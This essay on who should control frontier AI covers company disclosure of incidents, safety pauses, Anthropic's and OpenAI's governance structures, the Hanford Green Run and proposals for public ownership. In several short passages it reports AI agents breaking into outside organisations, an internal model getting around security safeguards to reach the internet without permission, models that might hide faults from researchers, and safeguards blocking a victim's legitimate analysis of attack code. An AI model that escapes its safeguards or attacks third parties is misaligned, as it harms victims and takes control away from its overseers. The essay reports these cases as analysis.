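| Meta | Broke into one company | On 5 August Meta blamed an error in the set-up of a test by Irregular, an outside security firm |
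| Google | Broke into three companies the previous May | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal* |

Anthropic's announcement is the best evidence of candour in this group, because the company searched its own records and published what it found. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's admission, though, when every AI company could expect questions. Outsiders cannot know whether Google would have disclosed its cases without the newspaper's inquiry.

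A break-in is harder to hide than a polluted well, because the victim has its own records and may notice within days. But the victim may not know whom to blame. In September the research lab Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled those of earlier OpenAI agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. A near miss inside a company leaves outsiders with no evidence. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, the public might not have heard about the alerts in May and June.

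### Pauses, delays and closed doors

The same companies have also given up time and sales for safety. OpenAI's public products block dangerous hacking requests, and the company invites defenders to apply for access to its cyber-capable models through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Blocking these requests makes the models less useful to criminals, but it can also obstruct their victims. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, safeguards blocked its requests for containing real attack code, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. Hugging Face did not conclude that companies should drop their safeguards, and OpenAI later admitted it to the programme.

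Pausing work is a more demanding form of restraint. In August OpenAI was still holding back some model work, including the release of Astra. In September an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard reported that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and that the company said this put it at a competitive disadvantage. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

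On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by then. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that no safety incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic also held back general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while it continued testing.

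The company added an experimental 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The wait gives researchers some time to examine the model before it influences its successor, though they may need much longer to find a fault that the model can hide.

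### How long can restraint last?

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. The revision removed a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

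A reasonable argument for this change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the careless company may build the most powerful model first, so the pause could make the world less safe. Amodei similarly argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI before democracies do. But every company can make this argument about its rivals. The revised policy also leaves a company free to continue when the race is closest, which is when it has the most reason to cut corners.

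The delays of 2026 show that companies will sometimes give up weeks of progress when no law requires it. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of this than OpenAI's September pause, because OpenAI was responding to a failure and had its reputation to repair. But Anthropic also had a reputation to repair, because its models had broken into three organisations earlier in the year.

The delays are also short enough for the companies to tolerate. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A company with a three-month lead could take two six-week delays before a rival that never paused caught up. Amodei has proposed an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use new models to improve their successors, but Anthropic has imposed only 14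 days on itself. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would wait if its competitors had to wait too. OpenAI likewise wants common standards so that careful companies do not lose out to faster ones.

Investors have hardly had time to react. Anthropic had been a listed company for 11 days when it announced the delay. Some companies also use trusts or special classes of shares to limit what investors can demand. A pause would be a harder test if it lasted for months while a rival took the lead and customers began to leave. None of the reported delays has met those conditions, and each company that paused can decide when to start again.

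If rules slowed every company equally, each would lose less by pausing, but it would still have a reason to hide problems. DuPont withheld the results of its blood tests because silence was profitable, with or without a race against a rival. An AI company that discovered a serious fault in a popular model could face the same temptation even if all its competitors had agreed to slow down.

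## Can a company bind itself to the public interest?

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because the pledge was only company policy. A promise is harder to break if someone outside management has to agree first. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to arrange this. Both are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Each has also given a separate body power over its board.

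### What the law requires

In an ordinary American company, only shareholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them for failing in their duties, as Anthropic noted when explaining its governance in 2023. Companies often pay directors in shares. Directors therefore have strong reasons to put shareholders' returns first, whatever they think of the public interest.

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose in the company's charter. The purpose in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law doesn't fix how much weight each interest gets. A board that carefully considers a safety concern about a profitable model has balanced these interests whether it holds the model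 back or releases it.

Shareholders who believe the directors have failed to do this can sue on the company's behalf. Together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion. Since 2% of that would be $30 billion, the $2 million threshold applies, and many investors could meet it. Winning would be much harder, because Delaware law protects directors who informed themselves properly and had no personal interest in the decision.

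Only shareholders can bring this kind of suit. Victims of a cyberattack cannot force the directors to weigh their interests, even if the directors are required to. Victims can still claim damages after a disaster, if the company has enough money to pay them. A shareholder who sued might want less caution, since shareholders lose money when a company delays a product.

Public benefit status protects cautious directors more than it restrains reckless ones. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the status lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. Under Delaware law, the board and a simple majority of shareholder votes can also remove the public purpose, unless the charter requires a larger majority.

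### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate financial stakes from voting power. The table is based on two accounts of its prospectus, one by Financial Express and one by Popular AI (2026), *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
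| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few specified matters | No |
| N | Business partners | None, with some legal exceptions | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main attempt to make its directors answer to someone other than investors. Anthropic designed it for five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The company's board chose the original trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the public has no say in who represents it.

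The trust has a single Class T share and no authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit reports that it also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It has to work through the directors it elects, who have that power.

That power depends on keeping the seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the seven-seat board as it stood in early October, before the listing. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since a director resigned in May. The other three seats were held by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, the company's president, and an investors' representative. With only six directors, the trust's three could not outvote the other three, and the chief executive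 had the deciding vote in a tie. The trust had therefore gone more than four months without the majority it was entitled to.

The trust's choices have also disappointed people who hoped it would specialise in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. The backgrounds of the three directors support this description, although someone who has run a drug company should have some understanding of delaying a valuable product until the tests are finished.

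The founders control most matters that the trust does not. Founder LLC's single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to vote the share, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos points out. If no majority of them agrees, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. Selling more stock to the public does not reduce the founders' percentage.

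Ordinary shareholders can vote, sell their shares and, if they hold enough, sue. But Anthropic warns them that they cannot change the result of a general vote "regardless of how they vote", unless the founders are deadlocked. A government that bought Class A shares would have the same weak vote. In 2023, Anthropic created a board seat for its newer investors to give them direct representation, but the founders now use their shares to choose who fills the seats that the trust does not.

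Unlike the trustees, the founders have a financial stake in the company. The prospectus lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven of them, including some options and some shares that Dario Amodei only votes on others' behalf. A delay that lowered the share price would cost them a great deal on paper. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The pledge weakens their incentive to avoid such a delay but doesn't remove it, because a lower price would also leave less for the charities.

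### How the trust could end

When Anthropic created the trust, it also created ways to change it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) lists three:

- The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors can agree on a change, but only until the trust gains the power to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

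The supermajority of shareholders needed to override the trust rises over time. Anthropic defended this failsafe by saying that the trust was an experiment and that people rarely get such a thing right on the first try. It gave no percentages in its 2023 announcement. In October 2026, loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the rules must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published. Outsiders could not judge how secure the trust was without knowing what it would take to abolish it.

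A paper discussed in Fortune (2026) rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, but says Anthropic has not resolved the tension between mission and money. The main difference is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust. This orderly way out may discourage investors from fighting the trust by other means, but the trustees also know that investors could end the trust over a sufficiently unpopular decision.

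Fortune's article appeared in June, before the prospectus was public. In October, Mowshowitz interpreted the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the trust's survival now depends less on outside investors and more on the founders and employees whose work it is supposed to check.

The balance will shift again once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed. The board will then divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no duty to its mission acquires the Class T share. The new holder could choose most of the directors, but they would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

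### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

At OpenAI, a board with a public mission has already defied the people who ran and financed the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a company in 2019 to raise money, with a cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had helped design this structure, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

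In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return. Five days later he was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him resigned.

The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, and the dismissal took effect at once. They could not make it last because almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. A board that owns a model's weights but has nobody to run or improve the model has very little custody of it. The directors had what Schlager and Ostrom call de jure authority, but they could not exercise it in practice.

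The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if a board decided to stop a dangerous release. The directors did not point to a particular hazard, and a law firm's review later concluded that product safety was not the reason for the dismissal. A board that could show employees an alarming test result might keep the support of more of them. Employees can also push a company towards caution. When Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Altman acknowledged that the company had more to do. Leike then joined Anthropic.

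The crisis worried Anthropic's investors and customers, who asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He said it could not. Anthropic's rules give insiders formal ways to resist the trust, so they would have less need to threaten to leave. This is not entirely reassuring for someone who wants the trust to be able to stop a release, because insiders could use those rules to overcome its opposition.

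### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its company into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. A charity cannot simply give away its assets, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, could have gone to court to block the change. They agreed not to after OpenAI made several commitments:

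- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- OpenAI must give notice before it makes significant changes to its governance.

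The commitment on safety and security goes further than ordinary public benefit law, which lets directors weigh a danger against the money they would lose by avoiding it. But the commitment leaves room for argument about which questions count as safety questions. For example, managers who shorten a test so that a product can launch on time could easily see that as a commercial decision.

The foundation is also less separate from the company than its powers suggest. When the new structure took effect, every foundation director except the chair of the safety committee also sat on the company's board. Directors who had approved a release at the company would have to reverse themselves to block it at the foundation. OpenAI promised that within a year the foundation would have at least one more director who was not on the company's board.

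The most important difference from Anthropic is the role of the attorneys general, public officials whom neither management nor investors appoint. But they could agree to weaken the commitments. One critic told Fortune that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a good price, he would not be surprised if it asked them to modify the 2025 agreement.

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's mission himself by suing in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the restructuring while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it in October. Musk owned a competing AI company, so he had commercial reasons to want OpenAI to fail. An attorney general has no such conflict but has many other charities to supervise.

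### A disputed release

Suppose managers at each company want to release a model next week, but a body responsible for safety thinks it is too dangerous.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows first? | Staff who test the model, and management | Staff who test the model, and management |
| Which body might object? | The trust, or the board's safety and risk committee | The foundation's safety and security committee |
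| Who can order a halt? | A majority of the board | That committee, or a majority of the company's board |
| What if the directors back management? | The trust can replace the directors it elected | The foundation can replace any of the company's directors |
| Who could undo the decision? | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Nobody formally, but staff and investors could revolt as they did in 2023 |

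OpenAI could stop the release in fewer steps than Anthropic, because its committee can act without persuading anyone else. It could do so in one meeting if it knew about the danger. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, two directors whom the trust elected. The Standard describes the committee's membership but no veto over releases, so they would probably have to persuade the full board.

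Stopping a dangerous release may be difficult even if the trust has filled all its seats. On the seven-seat board that Anthropic had before the listing, if the three directors outside the trust's control side with management, all four of the trust's directors must agree to stop the release. If each has an independent 80% chance of concluding that it is too dangerous, all four will do so only about 41% of the time. If one of the other three also opposes the release, the votes of any three trust directors are enough, and the chance doubles to about 82%. A single independent-minded director among those whom the founders elect could therefore matter a great deal.

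If the board approved the release, the trust could replace the directors with others who would vote differently, but it would have to find and elect suitable people within the week. That speed is doubtful, because the trust had already left one seat empty for more than four months, although trustees would presumably hurry if they feared a catastrophe. They might have to act after the launch. Anthropic could still withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls, but it could not undo what people had already done with it.

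Either company's overseers might also hear of the danger too late. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain major actions, such as handing over a sufficiently capable model or transferring a majority of the shares, but an ordinary product launch may not qualify. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

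Even honest managers cannot report problems they have not noticed. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly, so a committee that relied on management's reports would have learned of it no sooner. Anthropic plans to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access close to an employee's. They could give the trust a second source of information if they are allowed to report to it directly.

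### Is it good to keep investors out?

Supporters of these structures think investors, especially those who want quick profits, are the main threat to a careful company. Anthropic's arrangement makes it harder to carry out a hostile takeover or for shareholders to vote out its directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report. A fund that disliked a six-week delay could sell its shares, but it could not replace the chief executive with someone who would move faster.

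Anthropic has also prepared a legal defence for caution. It told investors in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, and that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests even in the long term. Anyone who bought shares after that warning can hardly claim to have been misled when the company postpones a model. Anthropic's management itself chose the delay announced in November, so the delay is good evidence that the structure permits caution but little evidence of whether the trust could impose it.

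Investors can still affect the company without winning a vote. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status could lead some investors to value the stock less, which would make raising money by selling shares more expensive. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking shareholders for patience.

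A company faces commercial pressure from its suppliers as well as its shareholders. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Anthropic needs enormous revenue to pay those bills, and no class of shares can exempt it from paying them. He also reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless AI helps it build better AI, and he reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. The delay in November went a little further than his reading suggests, but directors who took the spending commitments and the threat from rivals seriously would have found a much longer pause very hard to approve.

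Shutting investors out can also remove a source of warnings. The Straits Times notes that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Meta had spent years resisting activist shareholders who tried to raise these issues at its annual meetings. Those shareholders wanted more caution, but Meta's founder could outvote them, so the company did not have to listen. Anthropic's founders may be wiser, but ordinary shareholders could not correct their mistakes.

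Anthropic's prospectus describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Stewards must answer to the people they act for, but the founders' voting power does not depend on the approval of anyone Anthropic's models might harm. The trustees are supposed to protect those people's interests, but they answer mainly to one another, and to shareholders and insiders who may be able to overrule them. OpenAI's foundation has to answer to the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California, but most of the people a frontier model could harm live outside those states and cannot vote for either official.

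## What happens when the state is the custodian?

The simplest argument for public custody is that voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's founders or trustees. The United States tried public custody of atomic energy after the Second World War, when scientists could already build reactors and bombs but knew much less about what radioactive waste would do to people nearby.

### The atomic monopoly

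The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, which fuels reactors and bombs, under government control. It created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body with five members. The act gave the government a virtual monopoly and left no room for private commercial use, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010).

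Companies still ran the plants under contract. At Hanford in Washington State, where the government made plutonium for bombs, DuPont was the wartime contractor and General Electric took over afterwards. General Electric's health staff had day-to-day authority to decide when the plant could process reactor fuel.

To extract the plutonium, workers dissolved used fuel in acid. Most of the radioactive waste stayed in the liquid, but iodine-131 bubbled out as a gas and escaped through tall chimneys. From 1944 to 1947 Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of it (one curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second), according to ACHRE, a 1990s presidential committee that investigated American radiation experiments.

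The AEC inherited this problem in 1947 and greatly reduced it. Its safety advisers concluded that the risks people had accepted in wartime were no longer justified. Hanford let fuel cool for longer before processing it, so more of the iodine decayed, and installed scrubbers to clean the gas. By 1949 daily emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak. This is good evidence for public custody, because neighbours who did not know about the iodine could not have demanded the change, and a company interested only in profit would have had little reason to pay for it.

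### The Green Run

On 2 and 3 December 1949 the AEC and the Air Force deliberately undid these precautions. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August, and the Air Force wanted to learn how to find Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. Earlier tests with aircraft at Hanford had failed to detect the plant from more than two miles away because its emission controls were so effective. In October representatives of the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric agreed to release more gas.

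The Green Run was named for its "green" fuel, which had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 or more. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so about a quarter was left after 16 days, compared with about 0.04% after 90. The fuel therefore contained roughly 600 times as much iodine-131 as usual. The operators also left off the scrubbers, which normally removed about 90% of the iodine from the gas.

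*Examples of Post World War II Radiation Releases at U.S. Nuclear Sites* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, gives the results. The plant released about 7,800 curies of iodine, around twice what the planners had predicted, and a later estimate was 11,000. The weather was also wrong for the test, and the gas stagnated near the plant for several days instead of drifting away at altitude. Some vegetation had 400 times as much radioactivity as scientists then considered permissible over the long term, and animals' thyroid glands had up to 80 times the limit.

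Nobody has established who decided to go ahead in that weather. Jack Healy, who worked in Hanford's health division, recalled making the decision himself without pressure from the Air Force. But one of the two contractor officials GAO consulted said the AEC had not wanted to proceed and the Air Force had overruled it.

ACHRE judged that the test had quite limited effects on public health, since it added only about 1% to the iodine Hanford had released in its worst years. This was partly luck, because the planners did not know that people, especially children, would get most of their exposure by drinking milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk negligible but warned that his health staff would resist a repeat. Healy later said that Parker would have objected strongly to the original test if he had known about the milk.

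The benefits also seem to have been small. A 1952 AEC report on methods of atomic intelligence mentioned the Green Run only in a list of uses of a particular instrument.

### What secrecy cost

Nobody warned the people living around Hanford about the Green Run. The government kept the test secret for more than 36 years, until 1986, much longer than the almost 20 years DuPont hid its blood tests for C8. The secret came out after a local reporter, Karen Dorn Steele, began writing in 1984 about illness among farm families near the plant. According to Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Environmental Studies*, growing public concern led the Department of Energy to declassify thousands of pages of records. GAO later documented 12 other planned releases between 1948 and 1952 and could not rule out more, because the government's records were incomplete.

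Officials had a good reason to keep the purpose of the Green Run secret, since the Soviet Union could have used the information to hide its plants. But they also withheld information for weaker reasons. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to close to public fishing, but for many years Hanford published no figures on contaminated fish, partly because they might have revealed how much plutonium it was making and partly to protect its public image.

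Some of the deception began before the AEC existed. In 1946 security agents took a Hanford biologist to nearby farms and introduced him as an expert from the Department of Agriculture, so he could measure iodine in the animals without their owners knowing. During the war DuPont had proposed a practice evacuation of the Hanford camp, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, refused because it would endanger secrecy. In that case the company was more willing than the state to prepare people for an accident.

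ACHRE accepted that national security can justify secrecy about a test, but distinguished between hiding the purpose, the method and the risk. Officials may be able to tell people to stay indoors without explaining why. A state with a frontier AI model would also have to choose what to hide. It might want to hide the model's ability to break into an enemy's computers, and could easily end up hiding the danger to its own citizens' computers too.

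### Promoting and regulating

In 1954 Congress ended the monopoly. Officials wanted American companies to build reactors because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would win what one AEC commissioner called a "nuclear power race". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC to continue making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock, historians at the AEC's successor, conclude that a single agency could not do all three properly. The AEC gave priority to weapons and promotion, which gradually damaged public confidence in its safety work.

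The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted reactors to be safe, since a bad accident could have destroyed the industry, but it also feared that regulation would drive companies away. In 1955 one of its commissioners, Willard Libby, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Nobody yet knew how steel would behave under stress in a power reactor or how to limit exposure after a large accident. The AEC therefore let companies start building before it had settled every safety question, and planned to settle the rest before it let them operate.

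The weakness of this approach soon became clear. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a little-tested design, on Lake Erie near Detroit. The AEC granted the permit despite reservations from its panel of outside safety experts. The reactor partially melted down in 1966 but did not release dangerous levels of radiation.

Congress was a poor check on this enthusiasm. The committee that supervised the AEC complained mainly that it was moving too slowly. In 1956 two Democrats on the committee proposed that the AEC itself build six reactors, each of a different design, and Congress narrowly rejected the idea. In Bovens's terms, the AEC had a forum that could question it and impose consequences, but the forum's members often wanted more speed rather than more safety.

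In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. The law gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the rest of the AEC's work to the Energy Research and Development Administration (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025). This separated the regulator from the promoter for commercial reactors, most of which belonged to private companies.

The split helped much less at Hanford. The weapons plants passed to the research administration and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy, which continued to supervise its own plants. People living nearby did not learn about the Green Run until 12 years after the split. If a government owned and ran a frontier model, Hanford would be a closer precedent than the commercial reactors, because the regulator and the operator would both be parts of the state. Hanford is only one site, though, and judging whether public owners are generally less safe than private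 ones would require figures from many plants.

### Four kinds of public control

People who call for public control of AI may mean that the state should own shares without using their votes, own shares and use them, run the technology itself, or build a public alternative. These arrangements would give the state very different powers.

| | Who receives the profits? | Who runs and changes a private company's model? | Who decides on its access, release and shutdown? |
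|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | The state receives a share | The company | The company |
| Voting stake | The state receives a share | The company | The company, under a board the state helps to choose |
| State operation | The state | The state, or a contractor working for it | The state |
| Public alternative | The company | The company | The company. The state decides only about its own model |

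A small stake can give a government more control over a company than a large one. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, a stake worth billions of dollars, but it took no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel the same year, the government received a single "golden share", which gives it no part of the profits but lets it veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters abroad.

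President Trump has suggested similar stakes in AI companies. His officials disagree about what to do with them, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The treasury secretary prefers investment accounts for children, while the commerce secretary prefers a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI brings, and Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI.

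Press reports in 2026 put a possible government stake in OpenAI at 5%. Since the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, an ordinary 5% stake would not let the government choose any of them. The stake would bring in money if OpenAI became profitable, but the government could not use it to stop a release unless the agreement added a veto right, such as a golden share.

### Half of every AI company

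On 18 June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he wants to give the public votes in AI companies as well as money from them. The bill would give a public fund half of every company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or "AI services". The last category covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that officials would adjust as training methods improved. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work within 90 days.

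Companies would have to pay the tax in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the fund. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued shares, for example to employees, it would owe the fund an equal number. A company that underpaid would owe enough shares to raise the fund's stake to 60%, or 150 new shares in this example instead of 100.

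A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and place as many representatives as it could on each company's board. Commissioners would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Their representatives could put these goals ahead of the company's profits without other shareholders suing them. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

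Half the votes would usually be enough to win at a company with many small shareholders, because some of them never vote. If the holders of 80% of the other shares voted, the fund would have 50 of every 90 votes cast, or about 56%. At a company with a dominant founder, the vote could deadlock.

Although the bill is meant to give the public more say, it could weaken the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to represent the public. The bill gives the fund half of each class of Anthropic's shares, including the special class that lets the trust elect most of the board. The trust and the fund might then have to agree before they could fill those seats. If each class kept its present voting power, the fund would also have 50% of the general vote, and the founders' part would fall from 50.1% to about 25%.

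The fund would also have less power over a dangerous release than its 50% stake suggests. Shareholders do not normally vote on products, so it would have to act through the board. If its representatives filled half the seats and the other directors all wanted to release the model, the board would be tied. A tie would stop the release only if managers needed the board's approval, and the bill does not specify whether they would.

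Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that he expects the money to come from the companies' dividends, although he acknowledged that many of them are not profitable. Since the fund would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in total dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion.

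Roll Call also reports that the fund could not sell its shares. The bill's wording is narrower and bars only payments to the public that would require a sale. The commission therefore seems free to sell for other reasons, such as to invest in something safer. The fund could not bail out a failing AI company.

In AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), Sanders said the public would lose no money even if the AI boom collapsed. This is true in the sense that the government would not have paid for the shares. But families who had come to depend on payments of $1,000 a year each would feel the loss, and would have reason to oppose safety rules that threatened those payments.

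The bill is still in committee, according to BillTrack50, and has almost no chance of passing the present Congress. It matters mainly as the most detailed public proposal for turning ownership of AI companies into votes.

### Taking over the companies

Full nationalisation would give the state all the legal powers of custody. Socialist writers usually argue for it because they want the public to own the wealth AI creates, but others have reached a similar conclusion on national security grounds. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence. He expected the American government to take charge of a central project by 2027 or 2028, possibly through close contracts with the companies rather than formal ownership. Such contracts would resemble the arrangement at Hanford, where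 the government had the authority and a company supplied the workers.

Government control would be weaker in practice than in law. If a company's researchers resigned, as almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, the government could keep running the existing model but would struggle to build the next one.

Nationalisation would also be expensive, because the American constitution requires fair compensation when the state takes private property. Anthropic alone was expected to be worth $1.5 trillion before its listing. The tax in Sanders's bill is partly a way to avoid this cost, although companies would almost certainly challenge it in court.

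A national takeover also cannot reach models in other countries or weights that people have already downloaded. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended in August 1949, three years after the law that created the AEC. Several governments could run a model together, but one government acting alone can control only its own part of the technology.

### Public models and public computers

A state can also leave the companies alone and build its own model. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model in two sizes, the larger with 70 billion weights. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) from more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can examine Apertus much more thoroughly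 than a commercial model.

Apertus performed well for a fully open model but was far from the frontier. By a common estimate, training takes six calculations per weight for each token. Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which puts its training at about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is below the threshold for AI services in Sanders's bill. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, a commercial model from the same summer, took roughly 80 times as much computing.

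The difference in funding is larger still. The Swiss AI Initiative, which produced Apertus, received around 20 million francs and time on a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced chips. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power.

Other public projects mostly offer computers rather than finished models. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 chips. In 2025 the European Union announced a plan to raise €20 billion for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. The full €20 billion would be about 3% of what Anthropic alone has promised to spend.

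Apertus gives public employees practical experience of training a model, and gives schools, courts and hospitals an option that a foreign company cannot withdraw. But a model this weak gives the state no power over GPT-6 Astra. Its Swiss makers gave up the power to shut Apertus down when they published the weights. That is a reasonable trade-off for a model with modest abilities, but it would be much riskier for one that could attack well-protected computers.

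### The state as owner, customer and regulator

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government with a stake in AI companies cannot regulate them neutrally. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, quotes his warning that the government already buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them. The AEC's record supports his argument, since it put promoting nuclear power ahead of safety even though it did not own the commercial reactors.

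Sanders's bill would also give the government a financial interest in the companies' success. If a new safety rule lowered the fund's value by 10%, annual payments would fall by about $35 billion, or roughly $100 per person. A politician who supported the rule would have to explain that loss to voters.

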